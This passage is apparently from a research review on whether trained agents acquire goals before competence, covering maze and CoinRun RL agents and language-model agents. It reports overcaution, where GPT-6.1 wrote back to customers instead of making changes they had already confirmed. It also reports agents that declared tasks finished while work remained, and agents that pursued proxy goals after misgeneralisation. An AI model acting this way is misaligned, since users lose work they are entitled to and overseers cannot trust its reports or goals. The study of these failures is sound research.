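Suppose the mouse is on the top row, five squares to the right of the corner. In the first phase, half its moves are attempts to go up through the wall, so it needs about ten moves to reach the corner, compared with five in the second phase.

The second phase looks quite successful. The mouse gets the cheese whenever the cheese is in the corner, above the mouse, to its left, or both above and to its left. These positions cover about 29% of random placements, so the mouse succeeds in 57.5% of training episodes. In the rest, it walks to the corner and stays there, even if the cheese started one square to the mouse's right.

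Elliott and colleagues explain the jumps with a theory about the trade-off between performance and simplicity. They measure performance by regret, which is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient. Roughly, this is higher when the network's weights have to be set more precisely for the policy to work. Across 25 training runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

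The theory describes an idealised learner that considers all possible settings of the weights. After *n* episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

*nG* + λ ln *n*

where *G* is the regret and λ is the complexity. Regret counts for more as *n* grows, so the learner begins with simple policies and switches to a more complex one when *n*/ln *n* exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. The first two phases differ in complexity by 98. If the second had a regret 0.1 lower, the learner would switch after about 8,900 episodes. If the advantage were only 0.01, it would take about 114,000. Ordinary training adjusts the weights a little at a time and doesn't compare all settings, and how closely it follows the theory is an open question. The theory did correctly predict that complexity would jump whenever regret fell.

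The timing of the jumps depended on the training conditions. Elliott and colleagues trained agents under twelve combinations of two settings. One was α, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese. The other was the discount factor γ, which sets how fast the reward shrinks. The number of training updates before the second phase was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, this gives about 990 updates. With γ at 0.97 it gives about 740, because the reward shrinks faster with delay and the mouse has more to gain from a direct route.

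### Simpler goal or missing skill?

The early phases could be simpler goals that the mouse later replaces, or incomplete versions of a single skill. The first phase is hardly a goal. The mouse reaches the corner from any starting point, and would get there again if someone moved it, so it meets the cybernetic conditions of plasticity and persistence. But its choices don't depend on anything it sees. The rule "go up or left at random" describes them completely, and the mouse ends up in the corner because the walls stop it from going any further.

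The second phase is harder to classify. One interpretation is that the mouse's goal is the corner, with a weaker liking for cheese. On that view it has become competent at pursuing a proxy goal, and Elliott and colleagues note that stopping training after 2,000 updates would have produced a misaligned agent. Another interpretation is that the mouse is after the cheese but hasn't learned to move right or down, since it never makes either move in this phase. Cheese one square to the right would normally be a fair test of the mouse's goal, because reaching it takes so little skill, but the test fails here because the mouse doesn't move right for anything else either.

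The coin-game agent that Langosco and colleagues trained was easier to interpret because it kept all its skills when it ran past the coin. The mouse could be tested in a similar way by putting a wall in its path, so that it had to move right to reach the corner. If it moved right, it would have the skill to reach cheese on its right but not be using it. If it got stuck, the result would be unclear, because the mouse never met a wall inside the grid during training.

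On either description, the mouse's aim and abilities change together in the jump to the third phase. It starts heading for the cheese in every position, and it starts moving right and down. There is no period in which it heads for distant cheese but loses its way, or chooses the corner even though it can clearly go anywhere.

The corner phases are also not necessary. At some settings, the mouse went directly from the first phase to the third. The corner phases don't appear if the cheese is always in a random square, because nothing in training then favours the corner. A mouse trained only with cheese in the corner never learns to look for it elsewhere. The apparent early goal therefore reflects which shortcut the training mazes offered. Such goals don't always disappear as neatly as this one did. Brown and Young found that goals from one stage of training can persist through the next.

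### Comparing the three experiments

| Experiment | Sign of a goal | Sign of competence | Order during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Liu and colleagues) | A target in the rule that chooses actions | Pushing, gripping and finally success | Goal first, because the designers put it there |
| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | Plans that join boxes to targets | Extra levels solved with time to think | Plans and their benefits together, with no date for the goal |
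| Mouse and cheese (Elliott and colleagues) | Where the mouse heads | Low regret | Aim and skill change together, after a possible proxy goal |

The goal clearly came first only in the robot arm experiment, where training didn't have to produce it. In the other two experiments, the agents had to learn both their aims and their skills from the same reward. Because reward depends on results, it strengthens an aim only if the agent can already act on it well enough to succeed sometimes, and it strengthens a skill only if the agent uses it to do something that is rewarded. This is a reason to expect aims and skills to develop together in small agents trained from scratch. It applies less to a language model, which already has skills from pretraining.

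The measurements may also exaggerate how closely goal-directedness and competence are linked. Regret and solved levels both depend on the agent's goal and its skill, so neither could reveal an agent that had the right goal but very little skill. A better test would give every checkpoint a task that needs only the last step. The Sokoban agent could start behind a box that is one push from a target, and the robot arm could start with the block already gripped above the bin. An agent that reliably finished these tasks long before it could solve a whole level would have had the goal first, provided it also pushed boxes less often when no target was behind them.

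## When does a trained agent's goal become fixed?

A test can reveal an agent's goal only in a situation where the possible goals would lead to different actions. Training may never include such a situation, so an agent can become highly skilled while its rewards fit several goals equally well. Here, whether the goal or the competence comes first refers to their order in training time, including any second stage of training with a new goal.

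### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest early example is the coin game, CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels full of enemies and obstacles, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. The coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward.

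Moving the coin separated the two goals, but the agent's success rate alone would not have shown that it was ignoring the coin, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent may have done better only because it was good at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated for an agent that couldn't see it, so their agent may have had a weak preference for coins.

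Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But a little variety wasn't enough in a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, where Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

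### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Shah and colleagues tightened Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation by adding the first of these three conditions:

1. In the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
2. Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

By one definition, a model has a capability if a little extra training or a better prompt brings it out much faster than learning from scratch would. This definition does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal or any desire to reach it.

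The coin agent probably meets the first condition. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their program produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for, and a person could pick the right one by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 more steps of training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The standard agent's original training was 2,000 times as long. However, the method is their company's proprietary algorithm, so the result is hard for others to check.

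Shah and colleagues' first condition also suggests a test for the mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained, which went to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese. Researchers could copy the mouse while it still went to the corner and briefly train the copy with the cheese always on its right. If the copy learned to move right much faster than a new mouse, it would count as already having had the capability.

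### When training doesn't decide

An agent's own competence can create the situation in which two goals lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was a poor chopper, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required it to chop more, so nobody could have told from its early rewards which goal it had. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

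Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare such separating situations can be before training fails to determine which goal an agent learns. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops once an agent is within 0.05 of the best possible average. If only 3% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.03 on average, so training may well stop with that agent. In general, the proxy can survive if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward.

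That result shows only that a proxy goal can survive. In two of the study's three maze games, agents trained in the ordinary way kept the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. Other training methods keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the game where the cheese usually lay in the corner, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals.

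This makes it hard to say when a goal formed. While the coin agent has only ever seen coins on the right, its behaviour fits both getting the coin and going right, and there may be no answer to which goal it has. But its weights at each checkpoint already determine what it would do if the coin moved. A tester who kept the checkpoints could run each one on levels with moved coins to find out when a preference for going right appeared.

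The date would still depend on which goals the tester thought to separate. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level. When they made that wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 runs that reached it. But the agent's critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned different proxies, so a researcher who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

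### One goal after another

Most of this early work was on agents trained on one task. Brown and Young asked what happens when training continues with a different goal. They first trained 12 agents, each to find one object in small random mazes. The objects combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

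After 3 million steps, Brown and Young made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a red or black object. This gave them 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents in all. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* recommends comparing identical copies in this way, because any difference between them must have arisen after the copying. The difference could still be due to chance, since Brown and Young used only one random seed for each agent.

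They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape new to the agent. For each pair, they ran 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

They measured coherence by how well one score per object could predict these choices. The scores work like Elo ratings in chess. An agent should choose object A over object B with probability

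1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

where *V* is an object's score. A lead of 100 points means that the agent should choose the higher-scoring object 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of pairs.

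Across all the one-stage agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The preference for shape is probably not a general rule, because Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the kind of image-processing network they used.

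The effect of the second stage depended on the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross kept a strong preference for blue things and diamonds, and also came to value crosses. But an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross hardly learned to value crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. The two-stage agents as a whole showed similar patterns.

### A model from animal learning

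Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner theory of conditioning. In that theory, an animal learns about a cue only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. In an effect called blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone means food learns little about a light that is then added to the tone, because it already expects the food.

In the model, a few hidden numbers determine how much the agent values each feature, and an object's value *V* is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When there is only one object in the maze, the agent goes for it with probability

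e<sup>*V*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*V*</sup>)

Each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features until *V* reaches a fixed target. The target that best fits the data is about 1.4, at which the agent pursues its goal about 80% of the time. Existing values count toward this target, so the higher they are, the less new features gain.

In a simplified version where all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, an agent trained on a red cross ends up valuing red and crosses at 0.7 each. If the agent is trained on a red diamond first, it already values red at 0.7 when the red cross appears. That leaves it only 0.7 short of the same 1.4 total, so red and crosses gain 0.35 each.

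| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The simplified model reproduces the main findings that blue and diamonds keep their value after the goal changes and that red blocks much of the learning about crosses. It also predicts that the order of the two stages matters only when the goals share a feature, which is roughly what Brown and Young found. Their full model lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature affect the value of another. In the fitted version, crosses gain value more than five times as fast as black, which was also the colour of the maze walls.

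To test the full model, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They compared the full model's predictions with those of simpler models, including one that used only the last stage of training and one that used both stages but ignored their order. The table gives each model's average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, where 0 is perfect.

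| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The second column of errors is the harder test, because the model had to predict the effects of a kind of training it was never fitted to. The full model did much better than the one that used only the last stage, so an agent's current goal depends on more than its most recent rewards. The order of the training stages made little difference on average. The best possible Elo-style scores, fitted separately to each agent, would still have an error of 0.092, and the full model closes almost four fifths of the gap between random guessing and that limit.

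Brown and Young studied only one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages. The model also assumes that the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of crosses. That suits objects that combine a colour and a shape, but a goal such as "finish the report honestly" may not split into parts whose values can be added.

### What survives a change of goal

Navigation skills appear to transfer well. In Brown and Young's training curves, rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Some agents' rewards didn't drop at all, because the new object had a feature that those agents already pursued. An agent that had to relearn how to get around walls would presumably have taken much longer to recover.

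An agent starts its second stage of training able to reach almost any object and only then acquires a preference for the new one, so competence clearly comes before that goal. The experiment doesn't settle the order in the first stage, when the agent learns to navigate and to value its first object from the same rewards. Brown and Young measured preferences only after training had finished, so their results don't show whether an agent preferred red crosses before it could reliably reach them.

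Early goals may also have survived because nothing in the second stage discouraged them. An agent that preferred blue diamonds lost no points for this in mazes that contained only a red cross. If a blue diamond had been there too, every detour to it would have lowered the agent's score. In the model, unrewarded objects lose value during training, so an old goal should fade faster if the old object is still present. Using the first goal as the distraction in the second stage would test whether early goals persist even when pursuing them lowers the score.

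### Goals or cues?

One can object that none of these agents has a goal, and that red things may simply attract them as a lamp attracts a moth. A moth that flies to the brighter of two lamps would also have consistent preferences, and Elo scores could predict its choices. The resemblance to conditioning strengthens the objection, because the Rescorla–Wagner theory describes how animals learn about cues without assuming that they plan.

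Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to show that going to the wrong place counts as goal-directed, with a probability of 99.99%, while wandering at random does not. This formal check can't show when a trained agent's goal becomes fixed, because they generated the routes with simple rules instead of taking them from trained networks. The devices in the comparison could also detect only what was in the square in front of them, so the alternatives did not include a device that detected a distant object and headed for it.

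*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* offers better but mixed evidence from one of Langosco and colleagues' trained maze agents. In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers examined the square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The agent's choice depended partly on its straight-line distance from the cheese, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that weighed the benefit of the cheese against the effort of reaching it would respond to the number of steps, not the straight-line distance, so this looks more like a response to a cue.

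On the other hand, the agent kept track of where the cheese was. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels, or groups of activations, in one layer followed its position. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the choice square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing one activation out of 32,768 could often make the agent navigate to a spot with no cheese, although the researchers couldn't send it everywhere they liked. Since no visible cue could have attracted the agent to that spot, it must have used an internal record of a location.

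The wall tests and the maze tests suggest that these agents choose targets much as an animal responds to cues, but can be flexible in how they reach them. Brown and Young's agents also had to get round walls in mazes they had never seen, where an agent that simply moved towards red would often fail. Whether this amounts to having a goal depends on the definition. The agents meet Dennett's definition, since a list of preferences predicts their behaviour well, and the maze agent comes close to having the internal target that structural accounts require.

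Outcome devaluation would be a more demanding test. Researchers could place an agent trained on red crosses next to one, let it learn that crosses no longer earn a reward, and then return it to a full maze to see whether it still heads for them. But *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal can pass this kind of test without planning. It might have stored which places usually follow which others, and then attach the new value to what it has stored.

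To rule that out, researchers would also have to change the maze. They could train the agent near the end of a familiar route, where a door now leads to a different object, and then see whether it chose a different route from the start. Standard agents like these learn only when training changes their weights, so the retraining would have to be brief and limited to the end of the route. If the agent changed its first move without practising the whole route again, it would be choosing that move because of where it leads.

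## Do language model agents use their abilities for the goal they are given?

Maze agents have to learn their goals from rewards, but a language model agent gets its goal in the prompt, so testers know the goal and can measure how much of its ability the agent uses to pursue it. Most of the tests in this section compare finished models, so "first" here means at a smaller scale, and the question is whether models become good at a task before they fully use that ability. A few tests follow a model through a single decision, and none follows one through training.

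### Scoring a model against its own best

Everitt and colleagues express goal-directedness as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce 14 cm on average, and a model should be able to reach 18 cm given its abilities, but it builds only 16 cm. It scores (16 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.5. If a weaker model should only be able to reach 15 cm and does so, it scores 1 because it fully used its abilities, even though its tower is shorter. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated its abilities.

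Scores are less reliable for weak models. If the testers overestimated both models' potential by half a centimetre, the stronger one's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.44, but the weaker one's would fall from 1 to 0.67. The extreme case is a stone that craves cheese but can't move, an example from Rajcic and Søgaard. Its best performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero. This measure can therefore detect goal-directedness only in models with some competence.

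### Blocks and a noisy ruler

The tests take place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can reason in writing before each action, such as picking up a block or measuring it. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. According to the prompt, repeated measurements help and are unlimited.

A model that measured each block once would rank an 8 cm block above an 8.5 cm block about a third of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block would reduce this error to about a tenth of the time.

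There are four main tasks:

- Information gathering: find the two tallest blocks and stack them.
- Cognitive effort: given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. Five blocks allow 15 divisions.
- Plan and execute: work out the best division and build it. One action in five changes to a random one, and one reply in five includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
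- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts separately. They asked it to estimate one block's height, list possible divisions, calculate tower heights, pick the best division from a list and build a specified pair of towers. For information gathering, they then simulated a model that made full use of its measuring skill:

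1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error that the model made when estimating a height was its only job.
3. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the tower's true height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

The eight models tested, all now old, were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each did 30 runs of every task and subtask at each number of blocks, in March and April 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's responses.

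### What the models left undone

Most models fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

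The results for building were different. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built imperfectly, but about as well during the plan-and-execute task as when building was their only job, so they scored highly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when it was their only job, but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower because they left more of their ability unused.

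The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed at a certain height and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. But all the tests used the same simulated blocks, so a model that handled this environment awkwardly could do badly on every one.

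### Does a shortfall mean a lack of effort?

If the models weren't trying hard enough, encouragement should help. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, and it did better, but still not as well as its measuring skill predicted. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports that calling a task pointless or hopeless reliably reduced the effort of five older models and the quality of their work, as rated by another language model, while encouragement had mixed effects. But a model told that effort is pointless may do less just because it treats the statement as an instruction.

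The score depends most on the assumption that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model also underuses its abilities in the ability tests, they will look smaller than they are and its score will be too high. For example, a model that could build 19 cm but builds 16 cm should score 0.4. If the ability tests led testers to expect only 17 cm, it would score 0.67. A model that always measured each block once could get a perfect score, because it would make the same errors in both settings.

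Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the models would have seemed fully goal-directed if small tasks were no easier to stay committed to. Their results show that the models used more of their ability on the small tasks, but not that they used all of it. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in the height-estimation test as a separate sign of goal-directedness, so the same behaviour counts as ability in one measure and as effort in the other.

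The opposite error is also possible, because a large task may need skills that none of its parts require, such as keeping track of several results and deciding what to do next. A model without those skills would score below 1 even if it tried its hardest. Everitt and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right overall approach. On three of the tasks, though, all the models needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best.

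Long conversations also make models less accurate. To check for this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original task. The models generally did better than when they managed the task themselves, so length doesn't explain the whole shortfall. But this procedure also told the models what to work on at each point, so it would help both a model that was bad at organising its work and one that wasn't trying.

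In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) show a large shortfall that lack of effort probably doesn't explain. They studied systems that choose an agent's next action in a single pass, without writing out reasoning. In one test, the system read a history of events and a list of rules, then had to choose among nine actions by applying the first rule whose condition was true.

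JEV, a commercial system, answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly and chose the right action every time when given only those facts. When it had to work from the full history, it chose the right action 79.1% of the time. A simple program that applied the rules to JEV's own answers did so 99.6% of the time. If we treat 99.6% as JEV's full ability, and random guessing is right one time in nine, Everitt and colleagues' formula gives JEV a score of about 0.77.

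JEV lacked the ability to bring scattered facts together. When Li and colleagues added JEV's own earlier answers to the history, its accuracy rose to 96.8%, which would give it a score of about 0.97. It would be strange to conclude from its original score that JEV was only 77% committed to the goal, since it uses a single pass for every question and can't stop early.

Written reasoning helps models combine steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a whole problem when they could solve each step separately. Reasoning cut this failure rate from 49% to 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, and from 41% to 31% for a DeepSeek model. In Li and colleagues' test, the reasoning model GPT-6.1 chose correctly 92.8% of the time when working from the full history, and most of its errors came from misreading a fact. All the models that Everitt and colleagues tested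 could reason in writing, but most had no special training for it, so part of their shortfall probably came from poor skill at combining steps.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Everitt and colleagues' measure on the models of 2026. The closest newer test of how agents handle noisy measurements is a simulated laboratory. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 imaginary proteins. A high reading could mean a good protein or a lucky error, so the models had to keep choosing between measuring a new protein and repeating an old measurement. The paper compared them with a simple program that makes small changes to its best protein so far and repeats a fixed number of measurements.

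| Agent | Share of measurements that were repeats | True value of its final choice (best possible: 8.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often trusted a single reading, as the older models did in the block tests. Three of the others had the opposite problem and kept measuring the same few proteins. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because measurements were unlimited in the block world and scarce in the laboratory. Still, too little measuring doesn't explain all of the language models' failures.

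The models that repeated too many measurements seem to have done so because they couldn't come up with new proteins to measure. All three repeated fewer measurements when given a list of proteins they hadn't tried, which is information that encouragement alone wouldn't provide. A summary of their own results made little difference. In a version based on real protein data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different proteins without the list. With it, their final choices came much closer to those of the simple program.

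Intending to explore doesn't guarantee good exploration either. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. But the strength of that intention was almost unrelated to how new or informative their choices were, until they had a tool that estimated uncertainty. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had described a similar mismatch in an older model as the "knowing-doing gap". That model correctly worked out which option a standard formula recommended 89% of the time, but often chose a different one. If a tool can make a model's choices match its intentions, the mismatch is at least partly due to a lack of skill.

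Newer agents also leave time unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on the AutoLab benchmark, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of its time budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after about a fifth. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even when their results had recently been improving. That looks like weak commitment to getting the best result, although an agent may reasonably assume that its user also wants the work done quickly.

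But agents can also stop early because they plan poorly. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. In 71% of the incomplete runs, the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. When the researchers checked a plan and gave it to two of the models, both could usually carry it out. These models mainly had trouble finding the plan, which an observer who saw only that they had stopped could easily mistake for a lack of interest.

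### A model in a maze

Knowing what an agent believes about its situation could help separate these explanations. Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a whole maze as text and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no inner walls to as many as possible without blocking a route.

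In mazes without inner walls, all the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. The instructions were the same throughout, so the drop looks like a limit on skill. Arghal and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting because the model sometimes failed to finish its reasoning on the harder mazes, so the results may understate its ability.

The model also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, which is harder to explain that way. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key, but this is weaker evidence of an attraction than it seems, since about half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given object. In a better test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for a model with no preference. When a locked door blocked the route, it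 fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes interfered with the goal in its prompt.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to predict what was in each square. Before the model began reasoning, the probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but located the walls only roughly. The researchers treated these predictions as the model's map and checked whether its wrong moves would have been right if the map were accurate.

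| Maze size | Moves on a shortest route in the real maze | Moves on a shortest route in the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the map could explain 57.9% of the wrong moves. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about its own location or the goal's. Behaviour alone couldn't show this, because a step in the wrong direction looks the same whatever its cause.

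Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and the best move on a faulty map will often match the model's wrong move by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, which would be odd if the decoded map exactly matched the model's internal representation of the maze. The probe probably captures an imprecise version of the information that the model uses.

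A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the earlier activations, though it was rarely right. It predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Reasoning seems to make the model's immediate choice easier to decode, but its surroundings and longer plans harder to decode.

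### Information that doesn't control the action

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with ones from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in every layer always did. The model's choice therefore depends on information spread across the network, and no single layer that the probes read controls it.

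In a follow-up on the same model, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well its actions fitted its beliefs. They used probes to estimate where the model thought it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not taking the best action according to those estimates. Reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its apparent beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the probe's accuracy in identifying the model's exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

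The size of the gap is uncertain, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also give three examples that don't depend on such estimates. The model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, then tried to go that way.

Within a single decision, a model can have a goal and useful information before both reliably guide its action. Its written reasoning seems to connect them. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the researchers added a sentence claiming its second choice was correct, the model nearly always switched unless it was already very confident. Directly changing its activations had much less effect.

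In harder settings, probing hasn't yet shown whether a model lacks skill or isn't pursuing the goal. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the maze until the model came near them, it walked into walls and towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also went back to known dead ends. The researchers left these mazes out of the main study because they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

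### Is unused ability a case of competence first?

A score below 1 can have several causes, and different kinds of help would reveal them.

| Reason for the shortfall | What should help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Encouragement | Gemini 2.0 Flash measuring blocks, in part |
| Trouble combining facts | A summary of the model's own answers | JEV applying a list of rules |
| Not knowing what to try next | A plan or a list of options | Gemini 2.5 Flash looking for proteins |
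| A competing aim | Removing whatever triggers it | GPT-OSS-20B picking up a useless key |

Only the first and last are failures of goal-directedness. In the other two, the model is competent at parts of the task but not at the whole. A model that can measure and stack blocks may still be unable to build the tallest tower. Competence at the parts came first in such cases, but we can't infer from this whether competence at the whole task comes before commitment to it.

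The best evidence that competence comes first is from cases like Gemini 1.5 Pro's, where the model identified that it should measure again, could have done so without penalty, and didn't. These cases show that a model can have an ability without fully using it. But Everitt and colleagues found no strong relationship between ability and goal-directedness across the eight models, so their results don't show that models in general become competent before they become goal-directed.

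An agent that leaves an ability unused may have a strong tendency towards something other than its assigned goal. In Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, GPT-6.1 was less accurate than several weaker systems, mainly because it was cautious. In 16.7% of cases where the next step was to make a change, usually one the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back to the customer instead. It would score low on the assigned goal of completing the request, even though it was consistently pursuing caution.

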